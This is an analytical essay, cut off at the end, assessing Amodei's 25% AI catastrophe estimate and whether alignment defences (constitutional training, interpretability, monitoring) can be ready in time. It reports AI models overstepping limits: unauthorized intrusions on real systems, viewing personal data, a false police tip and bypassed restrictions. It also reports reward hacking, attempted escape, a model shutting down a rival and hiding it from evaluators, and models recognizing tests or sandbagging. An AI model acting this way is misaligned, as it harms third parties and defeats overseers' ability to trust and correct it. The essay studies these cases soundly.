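Saying that a takeover isn't inevitable doesn't justify a low estimate, because someone who thought it 95% likely could agree. Greenblatt could accept even Amodei's stronger statement, that disaster isn't probable from first principles, since his own estimate of 40% is below one half.

Zvi quotes a related complaint from Harlan Stewart, another critic of the essay. Stewart says AI companies have reversed the burden of proof by asking critics for definite proof that AI work will destroy the world, instead of showing that it won't. He also finds it odd to predict superhuman AI within a few years while relying on trial and error to make it safe, since trial and error takes time.

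Amodei's moderate version doesn't imply a low overall risk either, because small chances can add up. Suppose companies train 20 powerful models, each with a 1.5% chance of ending up with a destructive aim that nobody notices. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one model has such an aim is 1 − 0.985²⁰, or about 26%. If the models share training flaws, so that either all of them fail or none does, the chance is only 1.5%, but a failure would leave no sound models to help against the bad ones. Amodei expects failures to be at least partly shared. He doesn't estimate how likely a single failure is, so his argument is compatible with a very wide range of overall risk.

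Greenblatt guessed from the essay's tone that Amodei would put misaligned takeover at about 5%. If that guess is right, the two men disagree by much more than the difference between 25% and 40%, because Amodei's 25% also covers misuse and other disasters. If those other dangers were independent of takeover, their combined risk would have to be about 21% to bring the total to 25%.

A better reason for a middling figure is uncertainty about how hard alignment is. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) set this out in March of that year, seven months before Amodei gave his range of 10–25%. The company wrote that AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and that it wasn't confident this would go well. Catastrophe could come from AI that strategically pursues dangerous goals, or from more innocent mistakes in situations where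 much is at stake. Anthropic then described three kinds of scenario:

- In optimistic scenarios, existing methods are already largely sufficient for alignment, and there is very little chance that a safety failure causes a catastrophe.
- In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is a real possibility, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it.
- In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, so people should not build it.

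Anthropic didn't say how likely it considered each one, and hoped later evidence would show which was true. An example with made-up probabilities illustrates how uncertainty about which is true can produce a figure like Amodei's.

| Scenario | Chance that it is true | Risk of catastrophe if it is true | Contribution to the overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 30% | 1% | 0.3 points |
| Intermediate | 50% | 20% | 10 points |
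| Pessimistic | 20% | 80% | 16 points |
| Total | 100% | | About 26% |

The risk in the pessimistic scenario is below 100% because people might discover the problem in time and stop. Someone with these beliefs would say "about 25%" while thinking the true danger is probably either much lower or much higher. Most of that 25% comes from a scenario they consider unlikely. If they raised the chance of the pessimistic scenario to 40%, with 40% for the intermediate one and 20% for the optimistic one, their overall estimate would be about 40%, the same as Greenblatt's figure for takeover.

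*How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?* is a small play-money prediction market on which scenario the company will eventually settle on. Its prices give the intermediate scenario 56%, the optimistic one 11% and the pessimistic one 4%, with a 29% chance that Anthropic makes no such statement before 2030. They imply a 79% chance that Anthropic will choose the intermediate scenario if it does make a statement. Applying the market's proportions to the made-up risks in the table would give an overall risk of about 20%. But traders are predicting what Anthropic will say, and a company that sells AI would be reluctant to announce that nobody can make it safe.

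The persona theory and the cheating experiment are reasons to give the pessimistic scenario less weight, since researchers found a strange problem, explained it and mostly corrected it. Greenblatt and Byrnes expect the most dangerous systems to be unlike the ones in those experiments, which is a reason to give that scenario more weight. Anthropic says enough work could make the intermediate scenario safe, so the risk there depends largely on whether researchers finish that work before powerful AI arrives.

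## Whether alignment methods can be ready in time

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes three technical defences against autonomy risk: training a model on a written constitution, looking inside it for hidden problems, and monitoring its behaviour in use. He also proposes laws binding the whole industry, because one careless company could endanger everyone. The three technical defences are all unfinished, so an early date for powerful AI matters more to this part of his argument than to any other.

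### How the defences work

In constitutional training, Anthropic trains a model to follow a written document of values and principles. The model has to take the document into account in every training task, and Anthropic aims for a model that almost always follows it. The version published in January 2026 mostly explains principles instead of listing rules such as not helping anyone hotwire a car. It also describes the kind of person Claude should be, ethical but balanced and thoughtful, and Amodei compares it to a letter from a dead parent, sealed until the child grows up.

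He prefers character to rules partly because no list of rules could cover everything that millions of people ask Claude. He also relies on the persona theory, which implies that if a model takes on one of the characters it has learned from human writing, developers can try to make that character a good one. Constitutional training is therefore a way to stop bad goals from forming, but it doesn't give developers a way to tell whether it has worked, because a model that has absorbed the constitution might give the same answers as one that has only learned to sound as if it had.

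Amodei hopes to tell such models apart through interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. His April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes the field's progress. Researchers first examined single artificial neurons, the units that make up a model. Some responded to one recognizable concept, but most responded to a mix of concepts, because a model stores more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers then used sparse autoencoders, a technique from signal processing, to find combinations of neurons that each correspond to one concept. They call these combinations features.

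Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Researchers can strengthen a feature and see what changes. When they strengthened the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be at most about 3% of them.

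Researchers then traced how features affect one another, in chains called circuits. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model's "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which combines with "capital" to activate "Austin". By April 2025 researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

He wants these tools to work like a brain scan, finding a tendency to lie or seek power before it affects behaviour. In a small test of this idea at Anthropic, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but the teams knew the model had a flaw. By January 2026 Anthropic was also using such tools to audit new models before release.

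Monitoring is meant to catch failures that get past the other two defences. Anthropic watches its models in live use, inside the company and, where customers allow it, outside. It publishes the problems it finds in a "system card" for each new model, so that other companies know what to look for. Monitoring works better against small, frequent failures than against a single catastrophe, which might be over before anyone reads the logs. Disclosure also depends on how open the company chooses to be. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

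Amodei is fairly optimistic that constitutional training will hold up in new situations, but he says nobody can be sure. He wants several independent defences because he thinks it is right to be paranoid when humanity is at stake. If each of three defences misses a dangerous model 20% of the time, all three miss it 0.8% of the time when their failures are independent, but 20% of the time when they always fail together.

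A model that is good at deception could make training, testing and monitoring fail together by giving the right answers in training, passing its tests, and behaving well wherever it expected to be monitored. Interpretability is the defence least likely to fail with the others, because it doesn't rely on the model's behaviour, but it is the furthest from ready.

### His deadlines and his arrival dates

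Amodei's targets and forecasts come from different essays and interviews, and they look worse side by side.

| Target or forecast | When he gave it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude "almost never" goes against the spirit of its constitution | January 2026 | During 2026 |
| Interpretability can "reliably detect most model problems" | April 2025 | By 2027 |
| A reliable "MRI for AI", even for very advanced models | April 2025 | Within 5–10 years, or 2030–2035 |
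| Powerful AI, at the earliest | April 2025 | 2026 or 2027 |
| Powerful AI, at even odds | February 2026 | By early 2028 or early 2029 |

In 2025 Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and by his own dates interpretability may well lose. He said he would bet strongly on having a full "MRI" of AI models within five to ten years, but he worried that there might not be that much time. If powerful AI arrived at the end of 2027, the MRI could come two to seven years later, though he may have thought it could come sooner. He considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such powerful systems work.

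He suggested that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of it for interpretability research. But even a two-year lead starting at the end of 2027 would run out at the end of 2029, before the five years at the low end of his range had passed. The lead would be enough only if the research finished sooner than he estimated, or if powerful AI came later than he feared.

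The 2027 target is easier to meet. It is a company goal rather than a forecast, and tools that found "most" problems could still miss the rarest and best-hidden ones. Amodei also argued that the race isn't all-or-nothing, because each advance makes powerful AI more likely to go well. That seems right, and it is a reason to think the early arrival of powerful AI would raise the risk of catastrophe without making it nearly certain.

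He called the goal for constitutional training realistic, though it would need "extraordinary and rapid efforts". He didn't define "almost never". If Claude carried out ten million tasks a day and violated its constitution in one per million, there would be ten violations a day. That might not matter if the violations were rude replies, but it would matter a great deal if some were attacks on other people's computers.

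### The record in 2026

Anthropic became less confident during 2026 that its models were safe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk of misaligned actions by the company's summer 2025 models contributing to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". The rating in February 2026 was again "very low". In August the company raised it to "low", according to ITmedia's Japanese report *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to increased uncertainty after the company disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

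The rating was still "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 later in September, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and for Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with the November rating but complained that such judgements are "a function of vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel.

The ratings cover existing models, so a person can think today's Claude is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe and still accept Amodei's 25% estimate for powerful AI. But the rating got worse in the same year Amodei had hoped to make constitutional training almost fully reliable.

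Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its "low" risk rating on eight claims. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases this claim on four weaker findings. Experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately harmful training and a review of the training Anthropic actually used each make it "somewhat unlikely". The four findings could justify "very unlikely" if they were independent, but a model that hid its aims well could undermine several of them at once. Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe if such misalignment did exist, so the low rating depends mostly on the misalignment being absent.

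METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight and say they relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the reviewers doubted the methodology but agreed that the risk is low. Their agreement is some evidence that the risk is low, but METR was judging Anthropic's account of its models and had not investigated the models for this review.

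Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the incidents behind the change, four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the internet. In one case in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 viewed the personal information of someone associated with the organization. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model considered whether its target might be an unrelated third party in only 1% of its reasoning blocks. The model had first tried eight times to abandon the task. Anthropic was less concerned about this case than about the other three.

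Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose list of complaints Mowshowitz reproduces, says the company told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals, then later backed away from that claim. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic was blaming poor operational security and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence against what it already assumes. The other was a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

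The later explanation is more convincing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so a configuration mistake can't explain that case.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported more cases, in which Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data, and run commands on a server without permission. The company said these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier ones. In one, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip in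 July about an unsolved homicide. The police system flagged it as spam. Anthropic didn't find the submission until late September, and the department called the delay unacceptable.

Monitoring found the problems, but slowly. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some transcripts in which the models had internet access. Anthropic discovered the January intrusion in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

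Such a large search is good evidence that break-ins like these are rare, but weaker evidence about subtler misbehaviour. The reviewer was also a Claude model and might share the blind spots of the models it reviewed. For example, a model prone to motivated reasoning could fail to notice it in another model.

Anthropic also traced one likely cause of such behaviour to its own training. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports that in February 2026 the company undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April it paused changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month to review them, and found that more than 10% had faults, including broken tasks, wrong settings and opportunities to cheat.

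Researchers then deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its confinement, attack outside systems and change its own rewards. Neither the same model before that training nor Anthropic's released models showed such behaviour to a comparable degree. In January, Amodei had suspected that ordinary training was full of traps that developers would recognize only afterwards. The review confirmed this at Anthropic, which could start to fix the faults once it had found them.

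Anthropic's 2026 target says "almost never" without defining a threshold, so nobody can say for certain whether the company met it. Claude may well have met it in ordinary conversation, but the evidence is worse for models working alone on difficult tasks with access to other systems, which is most of what powerful AI would do. ITmedia reports that when several Claude agents competed in a test, Mythos 5 shut down a rival and tried to hide its bad behaviour from evaluators. The designers meant the test to provoke extreme behaviour, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in normal use.

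The deadline for the interpretability target hasn't passed. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that researchers could identify tens of millions of features, roughly the scale he had reported nine months earlier. They had made more progress in tracing circuits, and could now trace those involved in rhyming and in reasoning about what other people think. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that in September he named interpretability as one of the areas that would benefit from a slower pace, so he evidently doesn't consider the problem nearly solved.

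### When a model recognizes the test

Much of this evidence comes from tests, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Amodei acknowledged in January that this makes all testing before release much more uncertain. He was referring to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which recognized some of its tests, and to the test model that behaved worse after researchers changed its beliefs about being evaluated.

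Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if a misaligned model could recognize the test. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerously misaligned. A safe model always passes the company's test. A misaligned model always passes if it recognizes the test and fails 90% of the time if it doesn't. If the model never recognizes the test, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 1%. If a misaligned model would recognize the test 80% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 8%. The company would see the same result in both cases and might not know which case it was in.

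Anthropic made a similar concession in the August risk report, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company said that models might recognize evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, and that its methods for measuring this are imperfect. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, which would make it seem safe to release with less monitoring. If models understand Anthropic's monitoring better than the company thinks, they may be able to exploit the gaps.

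Anthropic has responded by making tests more realistic, with scenarios drawn from real internal transcripts, and by keeping other arguments that don't depend on the tests. Realism may help for a while, but more capable models require more convincing fake worlds, and a company can never fake a world in which the model has already taken power. Interpretability could help more if researchers could use it to tell whether a model believes a situation is real. The experiment on the test model's beliefs suggests that this is possible, but a single success is far from enough to establish a reliable method.

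The break-ins also show the opposite mistake, in which a model takes the real world for a test. SC Media reports that when Anthropic later questioned the Opus 4.6 model about the real system it had attacked, the model called the system a target built for the exercise 79% of the time, and otherwise said it was real but still part of the exercise. A model that mistook the world for a test in which harm didn't matter would be dangerous, as would one that behaved well only in tests. Developers can't prevent a model from mistaking the world for a test just by making their tests harder to recognize.

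### Whether the methods will work on much more capable models

Amodei's case for optimism starts with how training generalizes. He wrote in January that training at the level of character and identity had turned out to be surprisingly powerful, and that he expected it to handle new situations better than people might think. Newer models offer some support for this view. Anthropic said that many of the behaviours involved in the Opus 4.6 incident had changed considerably in later generations.

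Amodei also thinks researchers now have the right models to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that slowing down to do alignment research in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". By November he was arguing that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and that well-made AI would be among the best defences against AI that others had built carelessly.

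The bacteria comparison also weakens Amodei's argument. If researchers could learn almost nothing about the models of 2026 by studying those of 2023, they may not learn much about the models of 2029 by studying those of 2026. He would presumably answer that today's models can already plan, deceive and cheat, so researchers can already observe what future models will do better. That is plausible, but one limitation Anthropic lists for its own safety argument is that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

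Alignment methods also have to improve at least as fast as capability to keep the risk from rising. If misaligned behaviour stays equally common but each failure does ten times as much damage, the expected harm rises tenfold. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. The damage was small, but Amodei wrote that a more capable swarm with the same degree of misalignment could have been catastrophic. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

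In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. He objects that Amodei asserts, without argument, that operational excellence and moderate caution will be enough for later systems. The 2026 record doesn't settle this. A better-run company would avoid mistakes like faulty environments and a misconfigured test, which supports Amodei's view. But Anthropic takes such mistakes more seriously than most companies, and it still made them with models far less capable than powerful AI.

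Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower progress. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with help from AI, and he calls the companies' plans for such help "nebulous". Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which is hard to reconcile with a shorter schedule.

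Some evidence supports the hope that AI will do much of the alignment work. In an August 2026 study by Anthropic, automated researchers mitigated ten target failures. This is useful even though the failures were chosen in advance, since human researchers also usually have to know about a failure before they can correct it. But the failures that matter most for powerful AI may be ones that nobody has thought to target.

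AI also speeds up both alignment research and the development of powerful AI. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated AI was making research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. If alignment needs four more years at the old speed and powerful AI needs two, doubling the speed of both would cut those times to two years and one, so alignment would still be late. For both to finish at the same time, AI would have to speed up alignment research twice as much as work on powerful AI.

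It may do the reverse, because anyone can check whether a new training method raises a test score, but it is much harder to check whether a model is honest. Amodei is least sure about AI's progress on tasks whose results are hard to check. A company can partly make up for this by giving alignment a larger share of its people and computers. Anthropic took a step in that direction in November, when it was moving dozens of employees from developing new models to cybersecurity, monitoring and stronger safeguards, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*.

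## Misuse, seizure of power and job loss as parts of the risk

Besides autonomy risk, *The Adolescence of Technology* covers misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very fast change. These dangers presumably account for part of the 25%, and most of them get worse if powerful AI comes early. But Amodei's essays imply that an early date makes a permanent dictatorship less likely, which would partly offset the increase in the other dangers.

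### Misuse for destruction

Amodei asks the reader to suppose that AI does what people want and that anyone can rent an AI as capable as a genius. He starts from an essay written 25 years earlier by the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned that new technologies would let individuals do damage that had once required a state. Amodei thinks the motive and the ability to kill on a vast scale rarely occur in the same person. Somebody with the training to start an epidemic probably has a doctorate, a disciplined character and a career to lose, while most people who want to murder strangers lack the patience to get that training. There have been exceptions, such as the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed.

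AI could help people who want to release a plague but lack the skill. Amodei fears that a model could coach an ordinary person through the work for weeks or months, correcting mistakes as technical support would. As a made-up example, suppose that one person in a million would release a plague if they could, and that 30,000 people have the skill. The expected number with both is 0.03, so there is probably nobody. If AI gives the skill to 300 million people, the expected number rises to 300, and safeguards that stopped 99% of them would still leave three.

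Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely heard, is that few of these people would go through with it. Violent loners often act out military fantasies, which a plague doesn't fit. It could also infect the attacker, and most disturbed people would fail to complete months of careful work even with an AI to guide them. He calls this "very flimsy protection", because ideological terrorists do plan patiently and the motive has to arise only once. The objection still affects the size of the risk. If only one in a hundred of the 300 persisted, and safeguards stopped 99% of those, the expected number would be 0.03 again. Nobody knows the real values, so low and high estimates are both easy to defend.

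The evidence that AI helps unskilled people is weak so far. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. A randomized trial published the following month compared novices who could use mid-2025 models with novices who had only the internet. On the main measure, 5.2% of those with models succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and it can't show what later models do. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Amodei's argument, however, is mainly about people who lack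 the money and skill that such attackers already have.

Anthropic's constitution absolutely forbids Claude to help make such weapons. Because users can trick any model into breaking its rules, the company also runs classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous answers. For some models, they make up close to 5% of the cost of serving customers. A competitor could save money by omitting them, so Amodei wants laws that bind all AI companies. In June, Anthropic proposed letting the American government block the release of dangerous models. It also recommended screening orders for synthetic genes, watching for new outbreaks, and stockpiling protective equipment.

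An early date makes this danger worse because a model's abilities can spread within weeks. Defenses take longer, since protective equipment and outbreak monitoring require factories and public money. Even good safeguards at the leading companies work only until somebody releases an equally capable model without them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, notes that Chinese laboratories often publish the numbers that make up a model, which lets anyone remove its safeguards.

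But the timing of this danger may not depend on when powerful AI arrives. In January Amodei thought models were already approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could take someone with a science degree in another field through the whole process. Even if powerful AI slipped from 2027 to 2030, models would probably be good enough to coach an attacker before then. He also says he would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become possible, and thinks the risk builds up over a few years and across millions of people.

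Amodei's 2023 estimate covered catastrophes on the scale of human civilization, so only the worst attacks would count toward it. He speaks of casualties "potentially in the millions or more", but an epidemic that killed five million people, though horrific, would fall short of that scale. One attack that might reach it would use mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, which existing creatures might be unable to digest or fight off. In 2024 scientists judged that mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within one to a few decades. Amodei worries that a much more capable AI could shorten that time, so the arrival date of powerful AI matters for this danger.

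He worries less about cyberattacks, because they kill fewer people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up. Some evidence supports the second reason. According to Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox browser used Claude Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month of 2026 than in all of 2025.

### Misuse for seizing power

Amodei thinks the use of AI to seize power is probably a much greater danger than misuse by individuals. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and informers, who sometimes refuse orders. AI could replace them. It could direct millions of armed drones, read all of a country's messages to find dissenters, and befriend citizens for years to shape their opinions. It could also give a government better military and diplomatic advice than its rivals have. In his June policy essay, Amodei compared a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen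 facing World War II Marines.

He names the Chinese Communist Party as the most likely culprit, because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a surveillance state. He ranks democracies with strong AI next, then undemocratic countries that merely have large data centres, and then AI companies, including his own.

Amodei isn't confident that nuclear weapons would prevent a conquest of this kind, since AI might learn to find nuclear submarines or to disable the satellites that detect launches. A takeover through surveillance and propaganda might also never reach a point where a nuclear response made sense. He thinks other defences, such as drones that shoot down drones, would work only for countries with comparable AI. The first country whose AI can build the next generation of AI could keep increasing its lead.

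The early arrival of powerful AI raises the risk inside a democracy, because existing protections were designed for orders carried out by humans. Amodei wants courts and legislatures to oversee fully autonomous weapons, and he wants to ban their domestic use and stop the government from buying citizens' data in bulk from private companies. He also wants people facing legal action by the government to have AI as good as the government's. These changes would need legislation, so a president or general who wanted to misuse powerful AI in 2027 would face mostly existing laws.

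### Export controls and the danger of delay

The risk from a foreign autocracy is the only part of the catastrophe estimate that delaying powerful AI could increase. According to The Tribune, Amodei told CNN that going too slowly would put "the wrong people" in charge, and his essays make it fairly clear that he mainly meant the Chinese government. The argument that delay could increase this risk depends on chips.

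Training and running the best models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, and the United States and its allies control most of the supply. Testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to these chips, and to the tools for making them, the biggest controllable factor that could let China catch up. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that the Chinese company Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic argues that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in the ability of the best models. In September Amodei again asked for tighter controls. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that he also asked Washington to act against smuggling and against Chinese use of data centres abroad.

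In January Amodei estimated that China was several years behind in making advanced chips in large numbers, and he expected the critical period for building powerful AI to fall within those years. He doubted that export controls could hold China back for more than a few years, since it would eventually make its own chips. If he is right, democracies would still have a large advantage if powerful AI arrived in 2027, but probably not if it arrived in 2040. He doesn't draw this conclusion himself, and he would refuse to sell China the chips even if powerful AI were much further off. But it gives him a reason, which many of his critics lack, to think that an early date lowers one part of the risk.

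A slowdown by democracies alone would be even more dangerous, because each month of delay would shorten their lead by a month. In May Anthropic said American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. In September Amodei wanted an extra year or two for alignment research. A lead of several months is too short for that, and a lead of 12 to 24 months might be enough only if democracies used up nearly all of it.

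An example with invented probabilities shows how these effects could cancel out. It treats the dangers as independent.

| Danger | Everyone keeps racing | Democracies slow down alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 10% | 5% |
| Mass destruction by terrorists | 6% | 4% |
| Permanent dictatorship | 6% | 12% |
| At least one of these | About 20% | About 20% |

With these numbers, slowing down halves the risk of takeover but doubles the risk of dictatorship, so the total risk barely changes. A pessimist who doubled both takeover numbers, to 20% and 10%, would get a total of about 29% with racing and 24% with a slowdown. People who think alignment is very hard can therefore favour a slowdown even if they accept everything Amodei says about China.

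Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei's claim about the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities the lead would be in, how large it would have to be, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would cease to matter. A model that is slightly better at most tasks would not obviously enable a country to conquer others. Amodei's swordsmen comparison assumes a gap of three years, far wider than the present one.

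Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI strong enough to outweigh everything else. The same question applies to China. A government can't rule the world with an AI that won't obey it, so the harder alignment is, the less likely a permanent human dictatorship becomes. Someone who puts the risk of AI takeover at 80% can give such a dictatorship at most a 20% chance, and should worry much less about who builds powerful AI first. The argument from China is strongest for people who, like Amodei, expect alignment to be difficult but achievable.

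A hostile race would also make the other dangers worse. Anthropic concedes that if Chinese companies were close behind, American companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments might avoid passing safety rules for fear of falling behind. It proposes widening the American lead until that pressure disappears. The safety record of Chinese companies gives this argument some support. By Anthropic's account, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In one American government test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8% for American models.

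But a wide lead could provoke the race it was meant to prevent. If Chinese leaders believed the comparison with the swordsmen, they would have good reason to hurry, smuggle chips and steal models. People who reject Amodei's caution can also use the argument for a lead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as part of a case against any slowdown.

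Export controls are still a better response than racing, since they slow one side without requiring the other to speed up, but it is less clear how much time they gain. If Chinese companies have so little computing power, it is surprising that their models are only months behind. Anthropic attributes this to loopholes in the controls and to distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic may be right, though it would profit if Washington hampered its Chinese competitors. If it is right, the lead also depends on closing the loopholes and preventing distillation.

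### Job loss

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Earlier machines prompted similar warnings but usually created as much work as they destroyed. Amodei accepts that history and explains it with the example of farming. When a machine does 90% of a job, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, so employment may grow. Once machines do nearly everything, people move to other work, as American farm workers moved to factories.

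He thinks AI will be different partly because it covers most mental work at once. A graduate who couldn't find a job in finance could once try consulting or law, which require similar general abilities, but AI may take the junior work in all three. It is also improving faster than people can retrain. Developers can collect examples of the tasks AI still does badly and train the next model to do them better, which takes away the work that would have been left for people.

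The usual economic reply to fears of job loss is comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is worse at everything can earn a living by specializing in what they are least bad at. Amodei answers that if AI is thousands of times more productive than humans, dealing with a human might not be worth even a small amount of trouble, and wages could be very low. He is less sure about jobs in which people want a human touch. He expects many companies to adopt AI slowly, so his forecast for jobs extends to five years even though he expects powerful AI sooner.

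The forecast runs until May 2030, and the data so far give it only limited support. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The title of their paper begins "No Widespread Displacement". Amodei predicted that young people in exposed jobs would be affected first, but this gap is far short of the forecast loss of half of entry-level jobs.

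The sooner powerful AI arrives, the worse the shock to jobs. To soften it, Amodei has proposed insurance that replaces part of a worker's lost wages, tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs, and, if work disappears permanently, a basic income. He also suggested to Axios a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of the revenue an AI company earns each time someone uses its models, which he admitted was against his own financial interest. Most of these measures would delay the disruption or redistribute money, and he says policy can't directly give people a new sense of purpose.

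Even so, mass unemployment by itself doesn't belong in a catastrophe figure. Amodei described to Axios a future he considers very possible, in which doctors can cure cancer, the economy grows by 10% a year, and 20% of people have no job. That world would be painful and unfair, but rich enough to help people without work. If he counted it as a catastrophe, this one outcome could account for most of his 25%, leaving little for plagues, dictators and AI takeover.

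Job loss could still lead to a catastrophe. Mass unemployment helped bring Hitler to power in Germany in the 1930s, although unemployment of around 25% did not end democracy in the United States. Amodei argues that ordinary people have political influence partly because the economy needs their work, and he worries that if it stopped needing them, a few owners could control the government without breaking any law. He notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American GDP, that Elon Musk's already exceeded that share in January, and that AI could create fortunes well into the trillions. The economic risk is therefore better counted as something that makes a seizure of power more likely, because adding it separately would count the same disaster twice.

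### Indirect effects

Amodei's last category covers harm that might follow from AI's success. If AI compressed a century of science into a decade, people might live much longer or alter their own intelligence, and trying to increase intelligence might also make people less stable. Persuasive AI might start a new religion, or tell people what to do at every moment, so that they lived well but had no freedom. Many people might lose their sense of purpose if AI did everything better.

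Few of these would be catastrophes on the scale of civilization, and nobody has a good way to estimate the ones that would. Most of them depend on how fast life changes after powerful AI arrives. A slow change beginning in 2027 could be easier to absorb than a sudden one beginning in 2040. Amodei hopes AI itself will help people foresee and prevent such problems. That could work only if the AI were trustworthy and no tyrant controlled it, so the size of this danger depends heavily on how the earlier ones turn out.

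## How the risk depends on choices and on the pace of development

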